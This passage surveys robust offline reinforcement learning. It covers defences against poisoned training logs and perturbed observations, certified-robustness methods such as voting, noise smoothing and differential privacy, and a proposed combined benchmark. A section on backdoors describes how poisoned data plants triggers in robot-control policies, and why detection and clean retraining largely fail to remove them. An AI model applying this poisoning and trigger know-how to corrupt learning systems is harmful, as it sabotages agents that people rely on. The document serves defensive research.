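Evidence from image classification suggests that the two kinds of robustness can support each other. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) studies attacks that slightly change the inputs of correctly labelled training examples to lower accuracy on clean test data. Its defence is adversarial training, which minimises the loss at the worst input within a radius $\varepsilon$ of each training example and is normally used to protect a finished classifier from perturbed inputs.

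The argument is simple. If the attacker moved each input by at most $\varepsilon$, the original lies within $\varepsilon$ of the changed version. The worst loss in that neighbourhood is at least as large as the loss on the original. Averaged over the data, this gives

$$R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f, \mathcal D) \;\le\; R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f, \widehat{\mathcal D}),$$

where the left side is the classifier's ordinary loss on the original distribution $\mathcal D$ and the right side its worst-case loss on the perturbed distribution $\widehat{\mathcal D}$. Training that lowers the right side also lowers a ceiling on the left.

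Tao and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with two classes. One strong feature averages $+1$ in the first class and $-1$ in the second, while many weak features average $+0.01$ and $-0.01$. Every feature has noise with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.02 can reverse every weak feature's link to the class but barely affects the strong one. With 10,000 weak features, the best classifier in their model is 92% accurate when trained on clean data and 50% accurate when trained on the attacked data. Adversarial training ignores the weak features and reaches 84%. If the attacker instead exaggerates the weak features, ordinary training relies on them too much and accuracy falls to 90%. Adversarial training brings it back to 92%.

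Tao and colleagues report that adversarial training recovered much of the lost accuracy in experiments on the image collections CIFAR-10 and SVHN and a subset of ImageNet. They also caution that filtering out suspicious examples may leave nothing to learn from if the attacker has changed every example slightly. But in the standard corrupted log, most entries are correct.

The theorem holds only if the defender's radius is at least as large as the attacker's, but too large a radius makes the ceiling loose. The standard corruption of states would require a radius of one standard deviation, 14 times the largest training radius in RORL. In the one-slope example, training against the worst reading within that radius lowers the slope from 2 to 1, even on a clean log. The ceiling on the mean squared error is then 3.6, while the policy's actual error is 1 and ordinary training would have had no error.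 Smoothing strong enough to cover the corruption would therefore add far more error than deployment noise of 0.1 could justify.

The labels must also be correct. For a method that imitates actions, false states meet that condition if they are paired with the right actions. False actions and false rewards don't meet it. A false next state changes the value target, which serves as the label for the Q-function. Tao and colleagues also leave out sequential data, where an attacker could exploit the links between examples, so their result doesn't cover DT or RDT.

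*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping et al., 2021) extended adversarial training to poisoned data more directly. Its method generates poisoned examples during training and trains the classifier to resist them. These examples imitate the expected attack instead of applying the worst small change to each input. For a corrupted log, the equivalent would be to simulate false rewards or next states during training, whereas RORL simulates only small changes to the current state.

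Other evidence suggests a trade-off. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, reported that classifiers more resistant to perturbed inputs were more vulnerable to backdoors, in which poisoned training data teach a network to respond to a hidden trigger. The two-class example suggests a possible reason. Adversarial training makes a classifier drop many weak features and rely on strong ones. A trigger is a strong feature that the attacker has tied to a chosen label, and after adversarial training fewer weak features remain to outweigh it.

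*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao et al., 2022) later found that whether adversarial training protects against backdoors depends on the perturbations used in training. Training on spatially altered images gave notable protection against small-patch triggers. The supervised evidence suggests that adversarial training helps against corrupted data when its simulated changes resemble the real corruption, but it doesn't establish a general conflict or a general benefit. RORL simulates changes only within a small box around each state, and these mostly don't resemble real corruption.

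### Discard first, then guard against the worst case

Outlier-robust distributionally robust optimisation is meant to reconcile the two responses to large errors. Ordinary distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss on the worst data distribution within some distance of the observed one. Outliers have large losses, so the worst case gives them extra weight. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) therefore leaves out a bounded share of the samples with the largest losses and guards against unfavourable reweightings of the rest. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) allows for a share of arbitrary outliers together with small shifts in the remaining data.

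Applied to a policy that imitates a log of $N$ entries, a simple version would be

$$\min_\pi\; \min_{|G| = (1-c)N}\; \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G}\; \max_{\hat s \in B(s_i)} \ell\big(\pi(\hat s), a_i\big).$$

The set $G$ contains the entries that training keeps, $c$ is the share it may discard, and $\ell$ measures the error in the action. The search for a worst-case observation then covers only the area around entries in $G$.

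A two-stage version solves the reversed-action problem. The first stage fits the policy by absolute error, which gives a slope of 2. Every reversed entry then has an error of $4|s|$ and every correct entry has none, so discarding the 30% with the largest errors removes exactly the reversed entries. The second stage fits the remaining entries by least squares with the smoothing penalty, which gives a slope of 1.82, the same as smoothing on a clean log.

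In a real log, the record of the walker's recovery step might also have a large error, because the policy has seen so few like it. If such records make up 5% of the log and training discards 30%, it could discard all of them, and the worst-case search can't replace them because it covers only the area around the remaining entries. If $c$ is too low, false entries remain in the part where training acts on every large error. The user therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the corruption rate as well as the perturbation radius.

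Q-learning poses a further difficulty because its labels change during training. A large error may mean that a reward is false, or that a genuine reward has only just propagated to an earlier state through the value targets. Discarding samples with large errors early in training could block this propagation, much as RDT's early corrections flagged many clean entries. Sequence models need complete trajectories, so they would have to ignore a suspect label while keeping its time step in the history.

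RORL, RIQL and RDT do not use this two-step optimisation, so their results can't show whether it would work in offline reinforcement learning. RDT has only something like the first step, and RORL has only the second.

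## Does a guarantee against one attack say anything about the other?

A guarantee that corrupted data will reduce a policy's return only slightly implies almost nothing about how the policy performs under perturbed observations, and vice versa. But a guarantee about the actions a policy takes in each state can extend to the other attack. Some certificates against the two attacks can also be combined, though the combined protection shrinks quickly.

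### Two losses that add up

Let $\pi_0$ be a policy trained on a clean log and $\pi_c$ one trained on a corrupted log. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return with accurate observations and $J_\varepsilon(\pi)$ for its return under the worst attack of radius $\varepsilon$. Then

$$J(\pi_0) - J_\varepsilon(\pi_c) \;=\; \underbrace{J(\pi_0) - J(\pi_c)}_{\text{corruption loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{J(\pi_c) - J_\varepsilon(\pi_c)}_{\text{perturbation loss}}.$$

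Theorems about corrupted data bound the corruption loss, and the state-adversarial bound limits the perturbation loss.

In the one-slope robot example, the two losses constrain each other little. The robot's right action is $2s$, its policy is $ws$, and some of its logged actions have the wrong sign. The return is minus the average absolute error in the action, and the baseline for each policy is the slope of 2 that least squares learns from a clean log.

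| Training | Slope | Corruption loss | Perturbation loss at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, 30% of actions reversed | 2.00 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Squared error with smoothing, 30% reversed | 0.73 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Absolute error, 60% reversed | −2.00 | 3.19 | 0.20 |

The policies with slopes 2 and −2 lose the same amount to the attacker, although one is perfect and the other always acts in the wrong direction. A corruption loss of zero also doesn't limit the perturbation loss. If the right action were $20s$, a policy that recovered it perfectly would lose 2.0 to the same attack.

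Closeness between the policies themselves is more useful. Suppose that in every state the action distribution of $\pi_c$ lies within a total variation distance $h$ of that of $\pi_0$. By the triangle inequality,

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi_c(\cdot \mid s), \pi_c(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big) \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid s), \pi_0(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big) + 2h.$$

If a false reading changes the clean-trained policy by at most 0.010 and corrupted training data changes the policy by at most 0.002, then a false reading changes the corruption-trained policy by at most 0.014 (0.010 + 2 × 0.002). This bound requires the two policies to be within 0.002 of each other at every reading the attacker can produce, including readings the robot would never otherwise see. A guarantee on return with accurate observations doesn't establish this, because that return depends only on the states the robot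 visits.

### A bound on IQL's corruption loss

In the RIQL paper, Yang and colleagues prove a bound for plain IQL. Let $\pi$ be the policy that IQL learns from clean data and $\tilde\pi$ the one it learns from corrupted data. Their Theorem 3 states

$$J(\pi) - J(\tilde\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2M}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\sqrt{e_1} + \sqrt{e_2}\big) + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}.$$

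$N$ is the number of transitions and $R_{\max}$ the largest absolute reward. The terms $e_1$ and $e_2$ are ordinary imitation errors on the clean and corrupted data, which usually shrink as the dataset grows. $M$ measures coverage. The policy that IQL tries to imitate must visit any state-action pair at most $M$ times as often as it appears in the clean data, and the same bound must hold for the corrupted data.

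The total corruption is $\zeta = \sum_i (2\zeta_i + \log \zeta'_i)$. For each transition, $\zeta_i$ is the largest error that a false reward or next state can cause in the value target, over all permitted value functions, and $\zeta'_i$ is the largest factor by which the probability of any action in that state is too high or too low in the corrupted dataset. The logarithm keeps large factors from dominating the sum.

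Yang and colleagues conclude that IQL is robust if $\zeta$ grows more slowly than $N$. But the standard protocol fixes the corruption rate at 30%, so $\zeta$ grows in proportion to $N$, and a larger log doesn't reduce the corruption term. The constants are also large. Random reward corruption changes 30% of the rewards by about 15 points on average, which makes $\zeta/N$ about 9. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and with perfect coverage ($M = 1$), the corruption term is $60{,}000\,R_{\max}$, 300 times the largest possible difference between two returns.

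The theorem also assumes that IQL has already learned the optimal value function, but false next states prevented this in the experiments. Yang and colleagues justify the assumption for the Huber loss with unlimited data, provided that the errors in the value targets average to zero. Their own reward attack doesn't meet that condition, because it replaces 30% of the rewards with draws that average zero. The average recorded reward is therefore 70% of the true average.

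### False states break the assumption

The bound accounts for false states through $\zeta'_i$, which works best when states recur. Suppose a state appears 1,000 times in a log and the agent goes left half the time. Corruption then mislabels 200 other records, all with the action "right", as this state. The share of "left" actions logged for the state falls from 50% to 42%, so $\zeta'_i = 1.2$ and the contribution to $\zeta$ is only 0.18 per record.

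A walking robot almost never records exactly the same state twice. The theorem estimates action probabilities by counting exact matches, so if a state occurs once, its logged action gets a probability of 1 and every other action gets 0. If the agent could have taken another action there, the ratio is infinite and so is the bound.

This happens even on a clean log. According to the paper, $\log\zeta'_i = 0$ when nobody has altered the states or actions, but that holds only if the counts match the true probabilities. The coverage assumption fails in the same way, because a robot moving through a continuous space almost always visits states that aren't in the log.

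Read literally, the theorem applies to problems with a limited number of recurring states. A version for Walker2d would have to compare action probabilities over neighbourhoods of states and assume a limit on how fast the data-collecting agent's behaviour changes within each one. The theory of corrupted data would then include a smoothness assumption, but about that agent rather than the trained policy.

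### Counting corrupted entries instead of measuring them

*Corruption-robust offline reinforcement learning* (2022), by Xuezhou Zhang and colleagues, limits how many entries an adversary may change but not by how much. Yang and colleagues summarise it as showing that a loss of order $\sqrt c$ is achievable when an adversary corrupts a share $c$ of the entries. They point out that the IQL bound has the same order if $\zeta \le cN$. To meet this condition, each corrupted entry must add at most 1 to $\zeta$ on average, but a randomly corrupted reward adds about 30.

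The two approaches suit different errors. The IQL bound can cover a log in which every entry is slightly wrong, which would be the worst case for a bound that counts corrupted entries. But a single reward that is wrong by a million points would raise $\zeta/N$ by 6.6 on the Walker2d log. Zhang and colleagues, whose method relies on robust regression, would count that reward as only one corrupted entry.

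Any learner can lose some reward when its training data is corrupted. Suppose a log covers 20 actions equally, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and an adversary may alter 1% of the log, which is enough to change a fifth of one action's rewards. The adversary can then make that action's average reward look like 0.5 whether the true average is 0.7 or 0.3. If the best alternative is worth exactly 0.5, the log looks the same in both cases, and any fixed choice loses 0.2 in one of them. With more actions, each has a smaller share of the log, so the same adversary can do more damage.

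An online learner could at least try a doubtful action again. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues proved that offline learning is strictly harder to protect than online learning in problems with a linear structure.

Such bounds grow with the number of features $d$ that describe a state and action, and become useless when $d$ exceeds the number of recorded trajectories. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, which first appeared in December 2025, study problems in which only $s$ of the $d$ features matter. When the log covers one good policy, their bound is of order

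$$H^3\sqrt{s\,\kappa\,c}, \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad H^3\sqrt{d\,\kappa\,c}$$

for Zhang and colleagues. Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $c$ is the share of corrupted trajectories and $\kappa$ measures how poorly the log covers the good policy. With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, the bound is about 32 times smaller.

The most accurate regression method that Tran and colleagues consider has a squared error of order $c$, but it is impractical to compute in general. Their fast alternative is less accurate, with an error of order $\sqrt c$. At 1% corruption, that means 0.1 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. They also found that the usual form of pessimism, a separate penalty for each state and action, can make the guarantee useless in sparse problems, so their method avoids it.

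With episodes of 1,000 steps, $H^3$ is a billion, so these results show how the loss scales but not how large it will be. They also measure return with accurate observations, so they do not bound the loss from perturbed ones.

### Certifying by vote

A certificate gives a concrete number for a particular trained system. COPA splits the log into separate parts, using a rule that assigns each trajectory by its own contents alone. It trains one policy on each part and lets the policies vote on every action. Adding or removing a trajectory changes only one part of the log, and therefore at most one vote. If the winning action has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the decision survives

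$$K = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

such changes, or slightly fewer if the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up. Suppose 50 policies play Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, and 36 vote to move up while 11 vote to wait. The decision survives 12 changes, whatever the false trajectories contain. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, so this covers six replacements.

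COPA can also add up votes over recent steps. In an example from the paper, six policies split three to three on the current state, so a single change could reverse the decision. Over the last seven states, the vote is 36 to 6, and two changes could not reverse it. Adding up votes helped in Freeway, where the right action tends to stay the same for several steps, but it often didn't help in Breakout or a driving simulator.

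The vote does not protect against false readings. A poisoned trajectory affects one of the 50 policies, but all of them receive the same false reading, so one perturbation can change every vote.

The certificate does not cover the standard corruption benchmarks either. Trajectories in the Walker2d log average 276 transitions, so corrupting 30% of transitions affects nearly every trajectory. COPA also requires a discrete set of actions, which excludes robots controlled by continuous torques.

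### Certifying by noise

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify decisions against perturbed observations. Their method adds many random draws of Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to each reading and averages the resulting Q-values. If the averages for the best two actions are $q_1$ and $q_2$, rescaled so that the possible values run from 0 to 1, the decision cannot change within a straight-line distance of

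$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

With $\sigma = 0.1$, $q_1 = 0.8$ and $q_2 = 0.5$, the certified radius is 0.042. On a robot with 17 sensors, this covers a change of only about 0.01 in every sensor at once. More noise doesn't always increase the radius, because it also narrows the gap between the actions' averages. If doubling $\sigma$ to 0.2 moved the averages to 0.7 and 0.6, the radius would drop to 0.027.

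Freeway agents tolerated noise up to $\sigma = 1$, but in Pong the suitable range was only 0.01 to 0.03. At $\sigma = 0.03$, even averages of 0.99 and 0.01 would certify a total change of only 0.07 across the whole screen. The certified radius also depended on how the agent was originally trained. On Pong, a version of the smoothing penalty that Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020 gave the largest radii. On Freeway, ordinarily trained agents gained almost nothing from more noise.

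Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward of an episode, so individual actions may change. They give the attacker a budget $B$ for the whole episode, measured as the square root of the summed squares of all perturbations. The attacker may watch the agent and save the budget for critical moments. They prove that, in the worst case, such an attacker gains no more than one who spends the entire budget on a single number in the first reading. If the noisy policy reaches some reward with probability $p$ without an attack, it therefore still does so with probability at least

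$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big).$$

For $p = 0.95$ and $B = \sigma = 0.2$, the guarantee is 74%. Spread evenly over 1,000 steps, a budget of 0.2 allows a perturbation of only 0.006 per step. An attack that changes all 17 Walker2d sensors by 0.1 at every step needs a budget of 13. Certifying against it would require a $\sigma$ of similar size, which would make the robot's observations almost entirely noise.

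The certificates can still be useful for smaller attacks. On Pong and a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed average reward exceeded what undefended agents earned under a practical attack. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later used optimisation to compute a lower bound on the average reward without first estimating the probability of exceeding each reward threshold.

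### Certifying by privacy

Differential privacy is another way to certify training on corrupted data. It was developed to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its data. The training algorithm adds enough random noise to its updates that changing a few records barely changes the probability of any outcome, which also limits what a poisoner can achieve.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a bound on return. If the return lies between 0 and $b$, training on any log within the permitted number of changes gives a policy $\tilde\pi$ with

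$$J(\tilde\pi) \;\ge\; e^{-q}\big(J(\pi) - b\,\delta\big).$$

Here $q$ measures how much the changes can shift the probabilities, $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions, and $J$ also averages over the randomness of training. With $J(\pi) = 90$, $b = 100$, $q = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the guaranteed return is 54.5.

Each setting used 50 policies, trained on logs of 2 million transitions. Like COPA, the method can certify individual actions. The table gives the average number of changes that could be made without altering an action when the agents used DQN, a standard Q-learning method.

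| Game and method | Reward on clean data | Changed transitions | Changed trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, no noise | 20.1 | none | none |
| Freeway, noise 1 | 16.9 | 128.1 | 32.6 |
| Freeway, noise 2 | 16.6 | 145.5 | 58.7 |
| Freeway, noise 3 | 16.0 | 160.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | not available | 10.1 |
| Breakout, no noise | 385.4 | none | none |
| Breakout, noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
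| Breakout, noise 2 | 268.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | not available | 6.6 |

At a similar reward, the privacy method certifies nearly six times as many changed trajectories as COPA on Freeway, but only slightly more on Breakout. On Freeway, the 58.7 certified trajectories are 6% of the log, and the 145.5 certified transitions are 0.007%. The standard corruption protocol would change 600,000 transitions.

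The paper's main comparison is harder to accept. It reports that the method guarantees at least half the original performance with 7.17% of Freeway trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. But 0.008% of the 976 trajectories in this log is less than one trajectory, so the COPA figure must refer to some other total. COPA's reward certificate also covers only the first 400 of Freeway's 2,000 steps, because it requires searching every possible course of the game.

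The bound on return also works with continuous actions, which COPA does not support. On HalfCheetah with IQL, the average return on clean data fell by 6% to 14%, from 96.5 to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at noise levels 1, 2 and 3.

### Combining certificates

COPA's votes and CROP's noise can protect the same decision. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the average vote shares of the best two actions over many noisy copies of the reading, with $u$ policies voting. Changing $K$ trajectories moves each share by at most $K/u$. Vote shares lie between 0 and 1, so CROP's theorem applies to them, and the two results together certify a radius of

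$$r(K) = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(p_1 - \frac{K}{u}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(p_2 + \frac{K}{u}\right)\right].$$

For 50 policies, $\sigma = 0.1$ and average vote shares of 80% and 10%, this gives:

| Changed trajectories | Certified radius for the reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 0.039 |
| 15 | 0.013 |
| 18 | none |

Both protections depend on the same lead in the vote, so with each changed trajectory, the system can tolerate less error in a reading. Running the system also takes a lot of computation, since 50 policies with 1,000 noisy copies of each reading need 50,000 evaluations for every action. Each policy learns from a fiftieth of the data, which would be a single demonstration for the small Adroit logs in Xu and colleagues' combined test.

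Privacy combines even more easily with a guarantee for deployment, because its bound holds for any score computed from the trained policy. That score can be the policy's return under the worst observation attack:

$$\mathbb E\big[J_\varepsilon(\tilde\pi)\big] \;\ge\; e^{-q}\big(\mathbb E[J_\varepsilon(\pi)] - b\,\delta\big),$$

where the expectation is over the randomness of training. If policies trained on the clean log are certified to earn 70 on average under attack, the same privacy settings as before guarantee 42 after poisoning as well. This works with continuous actions, but it doesn't make an unsteady policy steady. If the clean-trained policies earn nothing under attack, the guarantee is zero.

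The bound also covers only the average over training runs, so a particular policy may do worse. Someone whose log is already corrupted can't compute the bound, because computing it requires the performance of policies trained on the clean log. COPA's vote is more useful in that situation. If a decision based on the corrupted log would stay the same after any 12 or fewer changes to that log, and the clean log differs from it by at most 12 changes, the clean log would have produced the same decision.

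## Can one policy be protected at both stages, and how would one test it?

A single policy can probably withstand both corrupted training data and perturbed observations, but researchers have hardly tested the two families of defences together. RDT's performance stayed steady under perturbed observations after training on corrupted data. The next closest attempt deals with changes in a robot's physics rather than in its observations. Poisoned data can make a policy fail only when a particular observation appears, so a good test has to combine the threats as well as the defences.

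### Changed physics in the data and at deployment

Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, train a target robot on a small log of its own data and a large log from a source robot, which is similar but moves differently. In one Walker2d version, the source robot's right foot turns by at most 0.45 degrees in either direction instead of 45. The source log accurately records the source robot, but its next states are wrong for the target robot. The target robot's own physics may also change after training, for example through wear.

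Their method, DROCO, builds on IQL:

1. Seven models learn from the target log to predict the next state from a state and an action.
2. For each source transition, every model predicts where the target robot would have ended up. DROCO keeps the lowest value among these predictions, $m = \min_i V(s'_i)$.
3. The value target mixes $m$ with the value of the recorded next state:

$$y = r + \gamma\big[(1-\beta)\,V(s') + \beta m\big].$$

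4. The Q-function fits the source log with a Huber loss and the target log with a squared loss.
5. The policy imitates the actions in both logs, with more weight on the better ones, as in IQL.

Suppose the recorded next state is worth 50 and the lowest prediction is worth 38. At $\beta = 0.5$, the target uses 44. At $\beta = 1$, it uses only the lowest prediction, 38, so a corrupted next state in the source log couldn't distort its own value target. But Qiao and colleagues did not test corrupted next states, and for half of their 32 pairs of logs they used $\beta = 0.1$, which would leave 90% of the error in the target.

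They also prove a guarantee for an idealised version, which uses the lowest value within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the recorded next state. If the changed physics moves the robot's next state by no more than $\varepsilon$, the return is at least as high as the pessimistic estimate from training. However, the proof limits only the average distance, which isn't enough. A change that moves the next state by 10 units in 1% of steps, and not at all in the rest, has an average distance of 0.1, but the states within 0.1 of the recorded one may not include the resulting fall. The guarantee does hold if no single step moves the next state by more than $\varepsilon$. A larger $\varepsilon$ covers larger changes but makes the policy more cautious, which lowers its score when the physics stays the same.

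### What DROCO achieved

The target logs contained 10% of the usual D4RL data, and each source log had about a million transitions. When the source robot had restricted joints, DROCO averaged 69.1 over sixteen pairs of logs. OTDF, which filters the source data by similarity to the target data, averaged 60.6, and plain IQL trained on both logs averaged 57.8. When the source robot had differently shaped limbs, the averages were 72.9 for DROCO, 64.1 for OTDF and 61.4 for IQL. DROCO had the best score on 17 of the 32 pairs, including one tie.

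For deployment, Qiao and colleagues changed the robot's joints or limbs, or used a min-Q attack on its next state. This attack moves the robot to the state with the lowest estimated value within a given radius. The table shows scores before and after the min-Q attack at a radius of 0.2, for policies trained with expert source data from robots with restricted joints. IGDF is another filtering method. (The later scores for OTDF and IGDF follow from the reported percentage losses.)

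| Robot | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 67.4 → 41.9 | 79.6 → 21.0 | 47.6 → 7.6 |
| Walker2d | 106.0 → 81.2 | 98.9 → 43.6 | 93.7 → 23.1 |

On HalfCheetah, OTDF scores 12 points higher than DROCO without an attack and 21 points lower under attack, so DROCO's lead under attack can't come from a higher starting score. But neither of the methods compared with DROCO was designed for changes at deployment, and the comparison doesn't include RORL or any other method that was.

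The Huber loss, a defence against bad training data, also seems to help at deployment. When Qiao and colleagues replaced it with a squared loss, the policies were less robust to every type of perturbation they tried. This is more direct evidence than RDT's combined test, because only one component changed. However, Qiao and colleagues report these results only as curves, and the Huber loss usually improved the unperturbed score too.

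Robustness to changed physics does not imply robustness to false observations. If somebody shoves a walking robot, it reads its new tilt accurately and has to react, but if its tilt sensor is wrong by the same amount, it should ignore the reading. A strong reaction to the reading therefore helps after a shove but hurts when the sensor is wrong.

Qiao and colleagues also corrupted 30% of the source states with the standard random noise, then tested the policies with accurate observations. On eight pairs of logs, DROCO's average score fell from 74.4 to 41.7, OTDF's from 70.4 to 35.6 and IQL's from 52.5 to 31.8. DROCO still scored highest, but IQL kept a slightly larger share of its score (61% compared with 56%). Normalising the observations raised DROCO's average to 48.7. Random rewards between −1 and 1 in 30% of source transitions did little harm, but that range is much narrower than the standard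 protocol's −30 to 30.

The target log stayed clean throughout, so DROCO always had a known set of reliable data. A researcher with one large log of doubtful quality could create a similar set by checking a small part of the log by hand.

### A plausible order for a combined method

A combined method would first repair or discount suspect data, then learn values with a robust loss, and then smooth the policy around states whose data still appear reliable. Smoothing comes last because it spreads any remaining errors in the values to nearby states.

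Trust should apply to each element separately. A record with a false action can still contain an accurate state, which is all that policy smoothing needs. For a policy that imitates logged actions, the loss could be

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[w_i\, e^{\beta A_i}\,\|\pi(s_i) - a_i\|^2 \;+\; \beta_P\, v_i \max_{\hat s \in B(s_i)} \|\pi(\hat s) - \pi(s_i)\|^2\Big],$$

where $w_i$ is the trust in the state and action together and $v_i$ is the trust in the state alone. A record with a false action would have a low $w_i$ but a high $v_i$. Training would hold both weights fixed during the search for the worst reading.

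The steps can be partly combined. RDT starts correcting its log halfway through training, once its predictions are good enough. A combined method could keep $\beta_P$ at zero until that point.

Researchers have tested parts of this sequence:

| Combination | Corrupted training data | Perturbed deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Repair followed by a robust learner (ADG with RIQL or RDT) | Yes | No |
| Discounting, repair and dropout (RDT) | Yes | Yes, after corrupted training |
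| Huber loss and pessimism about next states (DROCO) | States and rewards, in the source log only | Changed physics, after training without corruption |
| Smoothing and pessimism (RORL) | Yes, on small logs where it failed | Yes, after clean training |
| Smoothing added to IQL | No | Yes, after clean training |
| Robust loss and smoothing | No | No |
| Repair followed by smoothing | No | No |

The last two rows are the main gap. No published experiment seems to have added a smoothing loss to RIQL or trained RORL on a repaired log. RDT comes closest to the full sequence, but it does not repair states and has no smoothing loss.

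When the log is small, repairing corrupted data is probably a better first step than deleting it. In a preliminary test, Qiao and colleagues trained IGDF with the full Hopper target log and with 10% of it. Under mild changes to the robot's joints, the policy trained with the full log lost 18% of its score, and the one trained with 10% lost 56%. They removed far more data than a corruption filter normally would, but the result suggests that losing good data can also weaken a policy at deployment.

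### Backdoors

So far, the false entries in the training data have been unrelated to the perturbations at deployment. A backdoor attack links the two, because the poisoned policy acts badly only when its observation contains the trigger.

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, tested nine offline methods, including CQL, IQL and behaviour cloning, on three walking robots and a simulated car. With 10% of the data poisoned, the agents performed only 3.4% worse on average without the trigger than after clean training. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps (2% of a full episode on the walking robots), performance dropped by 63.2% on Hopper, 53.9% on HalfCheetah, 64.7% on Walker2d and 47.4% in the driving task.

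All nine methods were vulnerable. IQL lost 53.0% on average and CQL 49.5%. An offline version of soft actor-critic lost the least, at 44.0%. However, its return on Hopper was only 496 even without the trigger, compared with 3,559 for the best clean agent, so it had little room to fall there.

Separate tests of corruption and perturbation would miss the backdoor, because it does little damage unless a policy trained on poisoned data also encounters the trigger. A corruption test trains the policy on the poisoned log but runs it on normal observations, so it would show only the 3.4% loss. A perturbation test trains the policy on a clean log, and Gong and colleagues found that the trigger had only a minor effect on agents trained that way.

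Even a combined test can miss the trigger. Random noise is unlikely to reproduce it, and an attack designed against a separate clean policy would find it only by chance. An attack that searches for weaknesses in the trained policy itself might find it, but only if the trigger lies within the permitted radius.

Further training on clean data didn't remove the backdoor. Performance with the trigger present improved by at most 8.1% on any task, and on Walker2d it got slightly worse. Two methods for finding poisoned entries had average F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect detection, though they did much better in some cases, such as CQL in the driving task. A third method, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, succeeded for only 2 of 36 poisoned agents.

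The experiments did not include RORL, RIQL or RDT. A robust loss may not help much, because the agents learned the triggered behaviour and so probably had small errors on the poisoned entries by the end of training. Smoothing around clean states might help if the trigger changes the observation by less than the smoothing radius, but the poisoned entries would still train the policy to act differently when the trigger is present.

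### What recent papers perturb

Recent work on corrupted data still mostly evaluates policies with accurate observations. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* proposes RPEX, which keeps the offline policy, trains a second one online and chooses between their actions. The attacks continue after offline training, but they change only the copy of the transition that is stored for further training. The agent acts on the true state, and the final evaluation is also free of corruption.

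The results therefore concern learning from corrupted data in two successive phases. On Hopper with corrupted states, RIQL scored 78.3 after offline training, but further training on corrupted online data reduced this to 29.2. RPEX finished at 73.1. These scores don't measure how the robot would behave with perturbed observations. To test that, an attacker would have to change the state the policy receives before it chooses its action.

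RPEX reports that, on Hopper, corrupted data gave the policies heavy-tailed action distributions, in which extreme actions are more likely than under a normal distribution. RIQL's policy had heavier tails than IQL's. Offline evaluations usually hide this because they take the most likely action instead of sampling one. A combined test should choose actions the same way for every policy, or report results for both sampled and most likely actions.

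Qiao and colleagues write that earlier work covers either training or deployment but not both. They count the RDT paper by Xu and colleagues as work on training, overlooking its combined test of both stages.

### A test with four conditions

A better test would run every method under all four combinations of training data (clean or corrupted) and observations (accurate or perturbed). It should use tasks that RORL can learn from clean data, so that a low score after corruption can be attributed to the corruption.

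| Part of the test | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Full medium-replay logs for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper | They are the logs in the RIQL benchmark, and RORL scores 90.4 on the clean Walker2d log |
| Base methods | IQL, and RORL without its smoothing losses | One imitates logged actions and the other maximises a Q-function |
| Defences | Smoothing on or off, Huber loss on or off | Four versions of each base method separate the two effects |
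| Training data | Clean, or with false states, actions, rewards or next states | Each element affects the losses differently |
| Perturbation radii | 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | Radius 0 shows the effect of corruption alone |
| Attacks | Random noise, action difference and min-Q, with gradient steps against each trained policy | Attacks designed against another policy may be too weak |

Every version should normalise its observations in the same way, so that a given radius represents the same size of perturbation in each. The version of RORL without smoothing should keep the uncertainty penalty, because the underlying algorithm is unreliable on some of these tasks without that penalty.

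Corrupted training data may leave the policy's own Q-function inaccurate. A min-Q attack that uses this Q-function would then aim at the wrong actions, and the policy would look more robust than it is. Running the attack again with a Q-function trained on clean data, and keeping the lower of the two scores, would reduce this problem.

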